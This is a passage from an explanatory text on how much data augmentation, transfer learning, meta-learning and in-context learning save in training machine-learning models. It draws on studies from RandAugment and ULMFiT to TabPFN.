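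One way around this is to reuse a policy found on another dataset. The policy found on ImageNet also worked on small collections. With 2,040 photographs of 102 kinds of flower, it lowered the error from 6.7 to 4.6 percent, and with 3,060 photographs of assorted objects, from 19.4 to 13.1 percent.

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) showed that most of the search was unnecessary by replacing it with two settings, the number of operations applied to each image and a single strength for all of them. The operations are drawn at random from a list of 14. This leaves about 100 combinations of settings to try. On CIFAR-10, the Wide-ResNet had an error of 2.7 percent, against 2.6 percent with the searched policy. On ImageNet, the two methods performed equally well when used to train ResNet-50.

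The house-number results suggest a data-efficiency factor of roughly 8. A small network trained with RandAugment on SVHN's 73,257 core images was right 98.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.2 percent when trained with standard alterations on all 604,000 or so images. A larger network fell just short, scoring 98.3 percent with RandAugment on the core images and 98.5 percent with standard alterations on the full set. The extra images are easier than the core ones, so they probably helped less than the same number of ordinary house numbers would have.

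### Converting alterations into extra photographs

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured this kind of saving systematically. They used CINIC-10, which has the same ten categories as CIFAR-10 but, after cleaning, 193,523 training images. First they trained networks without augmentation on between 1,000 and 192,000 images and fitted a curve, *f*_ref, for accuracy against the number of images. Then they did the same with a given alteration to get a second curve, *f*_aug. The alteration's value at *x* real images is

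$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big) - x$$

The formula gives the number of unaltered images needed to match the accuracy reached with *x* images in the altered training set, minus *x*. Every network trained for the same 60,000 steps, so those given larger datasets did not benefit from longer training.

With 48,000 real images, the results were as follows.

| Alteration | Data-efficiency factor | Equivalent number of real images |
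|---|---|---|
| Blurring | 0.76 | 36,000 |
| Changing colours | 0.93 | 45,000 |
| Flipping top to bottom | 1.25 | 60,000 |
| Mirroring left to right | 1.88 | 90,000 |
| Random cropping | 2.59 | 124,000 |
| Mirroring and cropping | 3.79 | 182,000 |
| TrivialAug with mirroring and cropping | about 4 | about 192,000 |

TrivialAug applies a random alteration from a list of 14. The last row is at the limit of what the team could measure, because they had no more real images to compare with. Their fitted curves give a lower figure for that combination, about 100,000 extra images when starting from 50,000, so the conversion is approximate.

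An alteration's value depends on how much variety it adds and how closely its results resemble real photographs. To separate the two effects, the team trained the network on a fixed number of altered copies of each photograph, without the originals. With one TrivialAug copy (also mirrored and cropped at random) in place of each of the 48,000 photographs, the network did only as well as with 34,000 real ones. With four copies of each, it did as well as with 95,000 real ones. A distorted copy is less useful than a real photograph, but making more copies takes only computing power.

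This is also why the benefit of altered copies depends on the size of the dataset. The strong combination helped most at around 50,000 real images. Its benefit then fell quickly, because the real photographs already supplied the variety and the distortions mainly did harm. Mirroring adds less variety but produces believable photographs, and according to the fitted curves it still helps at up to 350,000 images. In the *RandAugment* experiments, the best distortion strength rose as the training set grew. This seems to conflict with the strong combination's decline, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, about the number at which that combination helped most.

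A bad alteration can make a dataset lose most of its usefulness. When Geiping and colleagues mirrored MNIST digits at random, training on 48,000 of them worked only as well as training on 12,000 to 19,000 unaltered digits, depending on the length of training.

The number of real examples that altered copies can replace also depends on the test. On photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, training with most of the strong alterations gave better results than the fitted curve predicted for even unlimited clean photographs. Blurring was one of these alterations, although it lowered the value of the dataset on clean test images. The clean training photographs didn't cover this kind of damage, and adding more of them could not fix that. Mirroring was very useful on clean test photographs but lowered the value of the dataset on damaged ones.

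### Building the symmetry into the network

If the benefit lies in telling the learner that mirroring does not matter, a programmer could build that into the network instead. One way is to run a network *f* on both an image *x* and its mirror image *x*′ and average the answers:

$$F(x) = \frac{f(x) + f(x')}{2}$$

Swapping *x* and *x*′ leaves the sum unchanged, so *F* gives the same answer in either order, whatever its parameters. Other tasks need an output that changes with the input. If a program predicts where a thrown box will land, rotating the whole scene should rotate the prediction too. Researchers call this property equivariance and write it as *f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*), where *g* is the rotation or other change.

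Geiping's team compared an ordinary network trained on mirrored copies of images with networks that had mirror symmetry built in. The ordinary network did better on small and medium datasets, and the symmetric networks caught up as the data grew, so the copies must do something besides teach the symmetry. In another experiment, the team built each category from rotated versions of a single photograph. Mirroring and cropping still improved the results, although no rotation can produce a mirrored or cropped picture. The team's explanation is that random alterations keep training noisy, which steers it towards parameter settings where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. Researchers associate such settings with better performance on new cases.

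*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result for networks trained to predict how simulated rigid objects move and collide. The physical laws are exactly the same after any rotation, shift or reflection of the scene, as long as the direction of gravity turns with it. With little data, a network with these symmetries built in did much better than a standard one. Training the standard network on randomly rotated, shifted and reflected scenes closed the gap, but only over thousands of passes through the data. In a single pass, where every scene was new anyway, altering the scenes made no difference.

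With practically unlimited data, the symmetric network still had about half the loss of the standard one at every computing budget tested. The curve fitted to the standard network's results has loss proportional to computation raised to the power −0.268, so halving that network's loss would take about 13 times as much computation. Much of the symmetric network's advantage could disappear in practice, because the team counted the arithmetic operations that training requires in theory, and two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. Their software for the symmetric network was also less efficient. They tested one task, with budgets about a million times smaller than those of the largest language models of the time.

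*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) applies augmentation to a much larger system. AlphaFold 3 predicts the positions of the atoms in proteins and other molecules, which keep the same shape when rotated. Its predecessor had special components for handling rotations, but removing most of the complexity from that part of the system had reduced accuracy only slightly. AlphaFold 3 has no built-in symmetry for rotating or shifting a whole molecule, and its training program rotates and shifts the molecules at random instead. The team wanted a simpler system because the old components were awkward to extend beyond proteins.

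That choice fits the broader finding in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) that a network's size, amount of training data or training method can matter more than its architecture for how well it learns a symmetry. The paper also found that networks' learned symmetries hold less well on new images than on training images. Built-in symmetry therefore seems most worthwhile when the symmetry is exact, as in physics, and fast software for it already exists. Altered copies are easier to adjust for photographs, where mirroring is fine for a cat but makes a street sign unreadable.

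### Why text is harder to alter

Few alterations to text are as safe as shifting a photograph by a few pixels. Removing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as with the "no" in "the scan shows no tumour". Reordering the words of "the dog bit the man" can describe a different event. Even swapping synonyms can change the meaning, because a "light" meal is not a "bright" one. To identify harmless changes, a program would have to understand the sentence, which is usually what the developer is trying to train it to do.

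Altered copies pose a further problem for language models, which learn to predict the text itself. A training program can distort a photograph without changing its label, but if it shuffles or misspells the words that a language model must predict, it changes the right answers too, and the model learns to write shuffled or misspelled text. Safer methods leave those words unchanged, for example by hiding some of the earlier words instead, or have another model write a well-written paraphrase.

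## How much data does training on another task first save?

In transfer learning, a developer pretrains a network on a task with plentiful data, then fine-tunes it on a task with little data. For example, a program that sorts film reviews can first learn what most words mean from the large amount of text that has nothing to do with films. Krizhevsky and colleagues used the same two stages for part of AlexNet's winning entry.

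In an image network, the early layers respond to edges and textures, and the later ones combine these into shapes and finally into categories. Edges and textures are useful for almost any photograph, so the developer keeps the layers that detect them. The developer replaces the last layer, whose outputs stand for the old categories, with one that starts from random parameters and has one output for each new category. In ResNet-50, a new last layer for two categories has about 4,000 parameters, while the rest of the network has about 24 million.

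The developer can then freeze the old layers and train only the new one, or fine-tune the whole network. Fine-tuning the whole network lets the old features adapt to the new task. But with few examples and large weight updates, it can also erase what the network learned in pretraining, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Pretraining gives the network a prior, as altered copies do, but this one comes from other data instead of a programmer's knowledge.

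### Pretraining without labels

AlexNet's pretraining still needed millions of labelled photographs. Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels, because the training program creates exercises from raw data that already contains the answers. Two such exercises are predicting the next word and filling in words hidden in the middle of a passage. To predict the next word in "she put the milk back in the ...", a network needs some grammar and some knowledge of kitchens.

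With images, a common exercise is to match two views of the same photograph. The training program crops, recolours and blurs each photograph twice, at random, and the network turns every resulting view into a list of numbers, *z*. Training rewards the network for giving the two views of one photograph similar lists and views of different photographs dissimilar ones. For view *i* and its partner *j*, the loss is

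$$\ell_{i,j} = -\ln \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau}}$$

where sim measures how similar two lists are, τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches, and the sum runs over all the other views. The loss is low only if *j* resembles *i* much more than the others do. Because colour and position change between views, the network does best by relying on what stays the same, which is often the object in the picture.

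*How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026) compared labelled and self-supervised pretraining on up to 2.3 million heartbeat recordings. Labelled pretraining taught networks to recognise six diagnoses. One self-supervised method hid some heartbeats and trained the network to identify them, and another trained it to match two neighbouring segments of the same recording. The team then froze each network and trained one new layer for other tasks. Self-supervised pretraining gave better results on tasks unlike the six diagnoses, such as detecting structural heart disease. A network can learn six diagnoses while ignoring much of the recording, so it may not learn features that another task needs.

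The paper calls self-supervised pretraining up to 16 times more data-efficient. That figure is a ratio of two power-law exponents, so it does not mean that self-supervised networks needed a sixteenth of the data.

### A hundred labels, or 1 percent of them

*Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) showed how many labels this approach could save for text. Its method, ULMFiT, has three stages. First, a language model learns to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. Next, it does the same with texts from the task itself, such as film reviews, again without labels. Finally, new layers that classify the texts replace the part that predicts words, and the network trains on the labelled examples.

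The training program limits forgetting in the last stage by changing only the final layer at first, then including one more layer after each pass through the data. It also makes smaller changes to the earlier layers, which hold the most general knowledge.

With 100 labelled film reviews and no other reviews, ULMFiT did as well as a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. For sorting news articles by topic, the factor was 20. The paper's best-known figure, a factor of 100, applies to film reviews only when the second stage also learns from 50,000 unlabelled reviews. For news, the factor was 50 with 100,000 unlabelled articles.

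The Wikipedia stage made less difference on the larger datasets. Leaving it out raised the error from 5.7 to 10.7 percent on a set of 5,500 questions, from 5.0 to 5.6 percent on 25,000 film reviews, and from 5.4 to 5.5 percent on 120,000 news articles. These are three different tasks, so size may not be the only reason.

*Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) tested SimCLRv2 on ImageNet photographs, keeping the labels of only 12,811 images, about 13 per category and 1 percent of the total. The network first trained to match altered views of the same image, making 800 passes through all 1.28 million images, and then trained on the few labelled ones. In a third stage, it predicted the categories of the unlabelled images, and a second network trained on those predictions.

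| Network and training | Labels used | Correct first guesses |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 1% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 1% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 10% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 100% | 76.6% |
| Largest network, SimCLRv2 | 1% | 76.6% |
| Largest network, from scratch | 100% | 80.5% |

The largest network, with 795 million parameters, needed only 1 percent of the labels to match an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on all of them. This doesn't establish a hundredfold saving, because the ResNet-50 is about a thirtieth of the size and the largest network did about four points better when it trained on all the labels. A saving of about ten times is easier to defend because it comes from comparing networks of the same size. ResNet-50 did slightly better with SimCLRv2 and 10 percent of the labels than with ordinary training and all of them, although the SimCLRv2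 version had also learned from a larger network's predictions.

Larger networks helped most when labels were scarce. Before the third stage, going from ResNet-50 to the largest network raised accuracy from 57.9 to 74.9 percent with 1 percent of the labels. The same change added only about four points in ordinary training with all the labels. By the simple bound on examples, a larger network should need more examples, because it has more candidates to rule out. Chen and colleagues suspect that larger networks learn more general features in pretraining, so they are more likely to have the ones a new task needs.

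People had also checked beforehand that each unlabelled image clearly showed something from one of the 1,000 categories. Chen and colleagues caution that because ImageNet is so carefully selected, it may not represent real uses of their method.

### Effective data transferred

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data, much as Geiping's team later did for altered photographs. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code, some starting from random parameters and others already trained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text.

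The effective data transferred, *D_T*, is the additional Python that a model of the same size would need, if it trained only on Python, to reach the same loss as the pretrained model. Suppose a pretrained model sees one million characters of Python and does as well as an unpretrained one that sees 50 million. Then *D_T* is 49 million characters. The team's results fitted the formula

$$D_T = k \, D_F^{\,\alpha} \, N^{\,\beta}$$

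where *D_F* is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning and *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode words and their positions. For pretraining on text, *k* was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, the formula gives

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times 300{,}000^{0.18} \times 40{,}000{,}000^{0.38} \approx 142 \text{ million characters}$$

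A model trained from scratch would need about 475 times as much Python to match this one. The paper's chart shows a ratio of roughly 1,000 for the same case, so the formula is accurate only to within a factor of about two here. The same calculation shows that the benefit shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows.

| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Effective data transferred | Data-efficiency factor |
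|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | about 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | about 73 |
| 30 million | 326 million | about 12 |

Pretraining is worth slightly more Python as the fine-tuning data grows, because a model with more Python can make better use of what it learned from text. But α is only 0.18, so ten times the fine-tuning data multiplies *D_T* by about 1.5, and the factor falls to less than a sixth of what it was. It would fall to a tenth if *D_T* were fixed. The two sources of knowledge also overlap, and a large enough collection of Python teaches a model everything useful for Python that it could have learned from English.

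The same pretraining saves more data for a larger model. Ten times as many parameters multiply *D_T* by about 2.4, roughly as much as a hundred times more fine-tuning data would. Pretraining on more closely related data also saves more. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, *k* rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. For the model with 300,000 characters of Python, those constants raise the factor from about 475 to about 1,800.

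The formula covers only what Hernandez and colleagues call the low-data regime, in which a model has at most a tenth of the Python it would need to come within 1 percent of its best possible loss. Well beyond that, pretraining did harm. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with about a million parameters did better when trained from scratch, and the pretrained ones failed to catch up even with far more data than they should have needed. The team calls this effect ossification. They had done little to adjust the training settings for fine-tuning, so better settings might reduce the problem. They also tested only transfer to Python.

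A later formula, in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), includes the amount of pretraining data as well. With *p* for pretraining data and *f* for fine-tuning data, the loss is

$$L = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

*E* is the unpredictability of the new task's data, as in the Chinchilla formula. *G* is the transfer gap, which is large when the two tasks have little in common. As *p* grows with more pretraining, the first term in the brackets approaches zero but *G* remains, and only more fine-tuning data can reduce the loss that *G* causes.

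### When training from scratch catches up

The strongest early evidence against relying on pretraining came from object detection, where a network must find every object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Most developers started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick and Dollár started from random parameters instead, made small technical changes so that training would work, and trained for longer. They used all of COCO, a set of about 118,000 photographs with boxes drawn by people, and also trained on parts of it. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a network finds more of the right objects and places the boxes more accurately.

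| Training photographs | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| COCO, 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| COCO, 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| COCO, 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| COCO, 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| PASCAL VOC, 15,000 | 77.6 | 82.7 |

With 10,000 or more photographs, pretraining saved training time but did not reduce the amount of labelled data needed. On the full set, the network trained from scratch was 3.5 points behind after a normal training period and caught up only after about three times as long. With 3,500 photographs or fewer, it never caught up. With 1,000 photographs, choosing the best settings raised its score to only 5.4.

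It also fell short on PASCAL VOC, despite the 15,000 photographs. Kaiming He and colleagues suspect that the number of photographs overstates how much data PASCAL VOC provides, because each shows 2.3 objects on average, compared with about seven in COCO. PASCAL VOC also has only 20 categories of object, while COCO has 80.

Pretraining helped least where position mattered most, perhaps because ImageNet labels name an object but do not give its position. When boxes had to be very accurate, the networks trained from scratch did better by about a point. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021), a follow-up with a newer kind of network, found that pretraining on labelled ImageNet images made training on COCO about four times faster but led to a slightly worse final score than a random start.

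Kaiming He and colleagues also counted the pretraining data, which people tend to leave out. Pretraining typically meant 100 passes through 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, or 128 million viewings, before the network saw any of COCO. Training from scratch took about 8.5 million viewings in total. But COCO's photographs are much larger, so the two approaches used about the same number of pixels.

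### Negative transfer

Ossification is one form of negative transfer, in which pretraining makes the result worse than training from scratch. Negative transfer can also happen with very little data, if the network learned a rule in pretraining that is wrong for the new task. *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model* (Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues, 2025) traced a case of this in cosmology.

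Their networks estimated properties of simulated universes, such as how much matter they contain and how strongly it clumps together. The input was the power spectrum, 79 numbers describing the amount of clumping at different scales. The team pretrained the networks on 22,000 simulations of the standard model of cosmology, in which neutrinos (very light particles) had no mass. They then fine-tuned the networks on simulations in which neutrinos had mass, which often take much more computation to run, and had the networks estimate that mass too.

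Pretraining reduced the number of neutrino simulations needed for a given total error by almost a factor of ten. The gain came from better estimates of the other properties, with little or no improvement for neutrino mass or the strength of clumping. When the team switched to a version of the power spectrum that is more sensitive to both, the pretrained network estimated them less accurately than one trained from scratch on the same few simulations.

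Matter can clump weakly at small scales either because neutrinos have mass or because clumping is weaker overall. The pretraining simulations had no massive neutrinos, so the network learned to read weak small-scale clumping as a sign of weak clumping overall. Fine-tuning on 50 simulations with massive neutrinos had to undo this. Afterward, the network used the small-scale numbers to estimate neutrino mass, and their effect on its estimate of overall clumping had reversed. The pretraining rule resembles the shortcut in the pneumonia study, where the hospital was a good clue to pneumonia until the source of the X-rays changed.

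The team also compared ways of carrying the parameters over. The best was to give the network a spare output that didn't affect the loss during pretraining, then use that output for the neutrino mass. The worst was to freeze the pretrained network, reduce each simulation to ten numbers from its last hidden layer, and train a new network on those numbers. With plenty of neutrino simulations, this second method gave a higher total error than no pretraining.

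### When freezing helps

In materials science, freezing the pretrained network had the opposite effect. In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026) tried to predict the formation energy of new materials, a measure of how stable they are. They took three networks that other researchers had pretrained on simulations of small molecules on surfaces, froze them, and trained a much simpler model to predict the energy from the networks' features.

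In one test, the two University of Tokyo researchers trained on alloys that were in a public database in 2018 and predicted the energies of alloys added by 2021. Some of these energies were far higher than any in the training data. For those alloys, the typical error was 0.88 electronvolts per atom when a simple model used frozen pretrained features, and 2.78 when a single network had adjusted all its parameters to the 2018 data. That network's predictions tended to stay within the range of its training data. The simple model's error was 2.26 when it used features designed by experts, so the improvement depended on the pretrained features as well as the simple model.

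Using three networks instead of one may explain part of the difference. Freezing also mattered much less for familiar materials, with errors of 0.055 and 0.063 on a random split of 9,024 layered compounds.

Wanjek (2026), in *Teaching AI to Venture into Uncharted Chemical Territory*, quotes Mizoguchi's conclusion that "more complexity is not the answer". The cosmology results suggest a narrower lesson, that freezing protects good features from a small, narrow set of fine-tuning data but also preserves bad ones. The Tokyo features came from millions of varied structures and already contained much of what the new task needed. The cosmology features came from universes without massive neutrinos, and ten features per simulation were too few to separate two effects that the network had never been trained to distinguish. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* reports that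 training only the last layer, with the rest frozen, beat training from scratch on film reviews but did worse on questions and news.

*Multi-Task Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a compromise for models of molecules and materials. The network keeps training on its pretraining task, predicting the forces on atoms, while it learns the new one. This made it more accurate on unfamiliar materials than ordinary fine-tuning did.

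Pretraining could not make up for a lack of examples from the task itself. Sugiura and Mizoguchi's pretraining data included yttrium, but their layered compounds contained very little of it, and predictions for one group of yttrium compounds were poor. Lithium was absent from the pretraining data but common among the layered compounds, and predictions for it were good.

### Where the data goes

Transfer reduces the data needed for each new task, but the pretraining data come on top. Suppose pretraining takes *P* examples, and each later task needs *S* examples from scratch or *F* after pretraining. For *n* tasks, transfer uses less data in total only if

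$$P + nF < nS, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{P}{S-F}$$

In the Python example, *P* is 24 billion characters and *S* − *F* is 142 million, so transfer would save characters overall only after about 170 similar tasks. For a single task, transfer raises the total from 142 million characters to more than 24 billion.

Few developers would mind, because ordinary text is much easier to get than examples of a rare task. The effort of getting data is usually a better measure than the number of characters, and pretraining can reduce the total effort even when it serves only one task. In *FastPM*, Yamamoto and Bayer (2026) pretrained a network on quick, rough simulations of the universe and fine-tuned it on accurate ones. It needed only 5 to 15 percent as many accurate simulations as a network trained on those alone. The total computing time for simulations, including the rough ones, fell by up to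 a factor of ten. Some developers make pretraining data with even less effort, from artificial patterns.

The amount of data used for pretraining also matters less when many tasks share the pretrained network. Thousands of developers can fine-tune the same published network, and a large language model can do many tasks without fine-tuning, given only instructions or a few examples in its prompt.

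## How can a model learn a task from a handful of examples?

Few-shot learning means learning a new task from a handful of examples, usually between two and a few dozen. One-shot learning uses a single example of each category, and zero-shot learning uses only a description of the task. These counts leave out what the model learned beforehand, so few-shot learning always depends on a strong prior. Researchers have built that prior by hand, trained it on many small practice tasks, and obtained it from ordinary pretraining on text.

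### One-shot learning on Omniglot

Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, which Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released in 2015 to compare people with machines. In its one-shot test, a person or program is given one image of an unfamiliar character and must find the same character among 20 images from the same alphabet, so random guessing is wrong 95 percent of the time. A program can first train on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets, including recordings of people drawing them.

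*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reports that people chose wrongly 4.5 percent of the time. They could probably do better, since they answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. A simple neural network trained to classify the 964 practice characters had an error rate of 13.5 percent. The best network of the time, which judged whether two images showed the same character, had an error rate of 8.0 percent when its training included many altered copies of the images.

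The researchers' own model, Bayesian Program Learning, had an error rate of only 3.3 percent. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that the model represents each character as a small program for drawing it, made up of strokes and the way they join. It learns from the practice alphabets which strokes and joins are common. Given a new character, it searches for a likely program that would produce the image, then looks for the test image that this program explains best. Two people may write a letter at different widths and slants, but they mostly use the same strokes, so the model can learn a lot from one example. It can also run the program to draw the character again. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from human ones were right 52 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

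This prior came largely from the researchers, who built in a good deal of knowledge about how pens make characters, so the model depended much less on practice. With only five practice alphabets, its error was still about 4 percent, while the simple network's rose to 23.2 percent.

### Comparing a new case with stored examples

A prototypical network turns each image into a list of numbers, without built-in knowledge of how pens draw characters. It is trained to give similar lists to images of the same category. To add a category, the program averages the lists for its few examples to get the category's prototype. It then assigns each new image to the category with the nearest prototype.

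Suppose the lists have two numbers each. Three examples of character A give (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 4), so A's prototype is (2, 2). Three examples of character B give (4, 2), (5, 4) and (3, 3), so B's prototype is (4, 3). A new image gives (3, 2). Its squared distance is 1² + 0² = 1 from A and 1² + 1² = 2 from B. The network converts the distances *d* into probabilities:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{-d_A}}{e^{-d_A}+e^{-d_B}} = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-2}} \approx 0.73$$

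The answer is A, with 73 percent confidence. No parameter has changed, so learning a new character takes one short calculation. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) points out that the method also reduces the number of comparisons. With 20 categories and five examples of each, a new image needs 20 comparisons instead of 100. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), which introduced the method, extends it to zero-shot learning by computing a prototype from a description of the category.

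The hard part is learning to produce useful lists. The training program gives the network thousands of small practice tests, called episodes. In each episode, the program picks a few practice characters at random, makes prototypes from one or a few images of each, and adjusts the network's parameters to improve its answers on other images of the same characters. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. The one-shot errors that Lake and colleagues collected show that meta-learning requires many practice characters.

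| Practice material | Characters to tell apart | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 alphabets | from one alphabet | about 30% |
| 30 alphabets | from one alphabet | 13.7% |
| 30 alphabets, plus rotated characters | from one alphabet | 6.0% |
| 40 alphabets, plus rotated characters | from different alphabets | 4.0% |

The last row gives results for the version of the test that most later papers used. This version is easier because it mixes characters from different alphabets, which look less alike. Each network in the table saw only one example of each test character, but the better networks had more training beforehand. Few people get that much practice, since most learn to write only one or two alphabets.

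### Training a good starting point

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, does change the parameters for each new task. It looks for starting values from which a few small corrections are enough. For a practice task *i*, the training program starts from parameters θ and takes one ordinary training step on the task's few examples:

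$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

Here *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α is the step size. The program then measures the loss of the adapted parameters, θ′, on further examples of the same task. It changes the original θ to reduce this second loss, averaged over many tasks.

Suppose each task is to predict a wave with a random height and horizontal shift. A network that trains on all the waves without adapting to any learns their average, which is a flat line. MAML's starting point may also predict the waves badly, but a few training steps on a handful of points from one wave fit it to that wave. In a very similar experiment, Finn's team got a good fit from as few as five points.

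On the easier Omniglot test, MAML had an error of 4.2 percent, almost the same as prototypical networks. The two methods may be more alike than they seem. In 2019, Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues found that MAML worked about as well on image tasks when it adapted only the last layer to the new task. Most of the benefit therefore came from reusing features the network had learned from practice tasks.

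### In-context learning

In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model could learn a task from a few examples without training designed for that purpose. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of text. To give it a task, they wrote a prompt (the text that the model continues) containing an instruction, some solved examples and a new case. In this method, called in-context learning, the parameters stay fixed, so the examples affect only the calculation for that prompt.

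GPT-3 got about 34 percent of three-digit additions right from an instruction alone, 66 percent with one solved example and 80 percent with 50. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, a much smaller model, had scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples in total, and the best fine-tuned model of the time scored 89.0. But GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

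Models learn from examples partly by copying patterns in them. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, components that search the earlier text for the current token and predict whatever followed it last time. If a story mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms", an induction head raises the probability of "Okafor". Some induction heads also match text that is only similar, which would let a model continue the pattern of a list of translations. Induction heads formed at the point in training when models abruptly got better at using earlier text. Olsson's team showed that they caused the improvement in small models, but for large models the evidence was mostly the timing.

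Examples may also just tell the model which familiar task to do. Sewon Min and colleagues tested this in 2022 by giving the examples random labels, so that a positive film review might be labeled "negative". Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy usually fell by no more than five percentage points. The models must already have been able to sort reviews, and they used the examples mainly to learn the format and the possible answers. This would also explain why a single addition helped GPT-3 so much. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Jerry Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that when every label in the prompt was reversed, the largest models tended to reverse their answers too, while small models mostly ignored the reversal.

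Experiments also provide good evidence that a network of this type can run something like a learning algorithm. Shivam Garg and colleagues trained one from scratch on lists of numbers instead of text. Each prompt gave examples of a rule that multiplied each of 20 inputs by a hidden weight and added up the results. From these examples, the network predicted the next answer about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for this problem. The weights were random and new in every prompt, so the network could not have recognised the rule from training. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a single simplified layer can carry out the same calculation as a training step. These were small networks trained for this purpose. Language models that learn from ordinary text probably rely on a mixture of copying, recognition and learning, and nobody has measured the proportions.

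### TabPFN: learning from small tables

TabPFN puts the learning-algorithm idea to practical use by filling in a missing column of a table, such as whether each patient in a hospital's records has diabetes. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on about 100 million artificial tables. To make each table, their program draws a random network of causes and effects, feeds random numbers through it, and picks some of the results as columns. It then hides part of one column, and the model learns to predict the hidden values from the rest of the table.

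After this training, a user puts a whole real table into the prompt and gets the missing values in one pass. In theory, the model approximates

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid D)$$

where *D* is the completed part of the table, *x* is a new row and *y* its missing value. Each *h* is a rule that could have produced the table. Every rule contributes to the prediction, and its weight *P*(*h*|*D*) depends on how well it fits the known rows and how often rules like it turned up in the artificial tables. The artificial tables are therefore the prior.

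Hollmann's team compared TabPFN with CatBoost and other programs based on decision trees, which had been the best choice for tables for about 20 years. On 57 datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns, TabPFN did better on average in a few seconds than the others after four hours of tuning. Given half of the rows, it matched the next best method given all of them. This data-efficiency factor of about 2 is modest compared with some of the savings from transfer learning, but it applies to tables on almost any subject.

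The original 2022 version of TabPFN handled tables of 1,000 rows, and the 2025 version handled 10,000. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the company Prior Labs, gives a limit of 100,000 rows for version 2.5 and a million for version 3, if the table has no more than 200 columns. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) puts the limit for version 2.5 at 50,000. Prior Labs also reports that version 3 beats tree-based programs on tables of up to a million rows.

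Comparisons by others are less favourable. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), version 3 scored slightly higher than two tree-based programs on small medical datasets (for diabetes, 0.842 against 0.828 and 0.819). It scored lower on two large collections of intensive-care records (on one of them, 0.792 against 0.819 and 0.817). *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found no overall advantage for the foundation models.

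TabPFN also doesn't use what the columns mean. A doctor who saw a column for smoking would expect it to matter for heart disease before seeing any patient data. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* argues that this kind of context is crucial when a table has only tens or hundreds of rows. A language model can supply it because it can read the column names.

### How many examples a prompt is worth

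Describing a task in words can reduce the number of examples needed, even when the developer also fine-tunes the model. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) measured this saving with RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned it in two ways, using between 10 examples and the full dataset. The first was ordinary fine-tuning with a new last layer. The second used a prompt to turn the task into filling in a missing word. For example, one passage described the French law on marrying a dead person. The prompt added "Based on the previous passage", then the question and a blank, which the model learned to fill with "yes" or "no".

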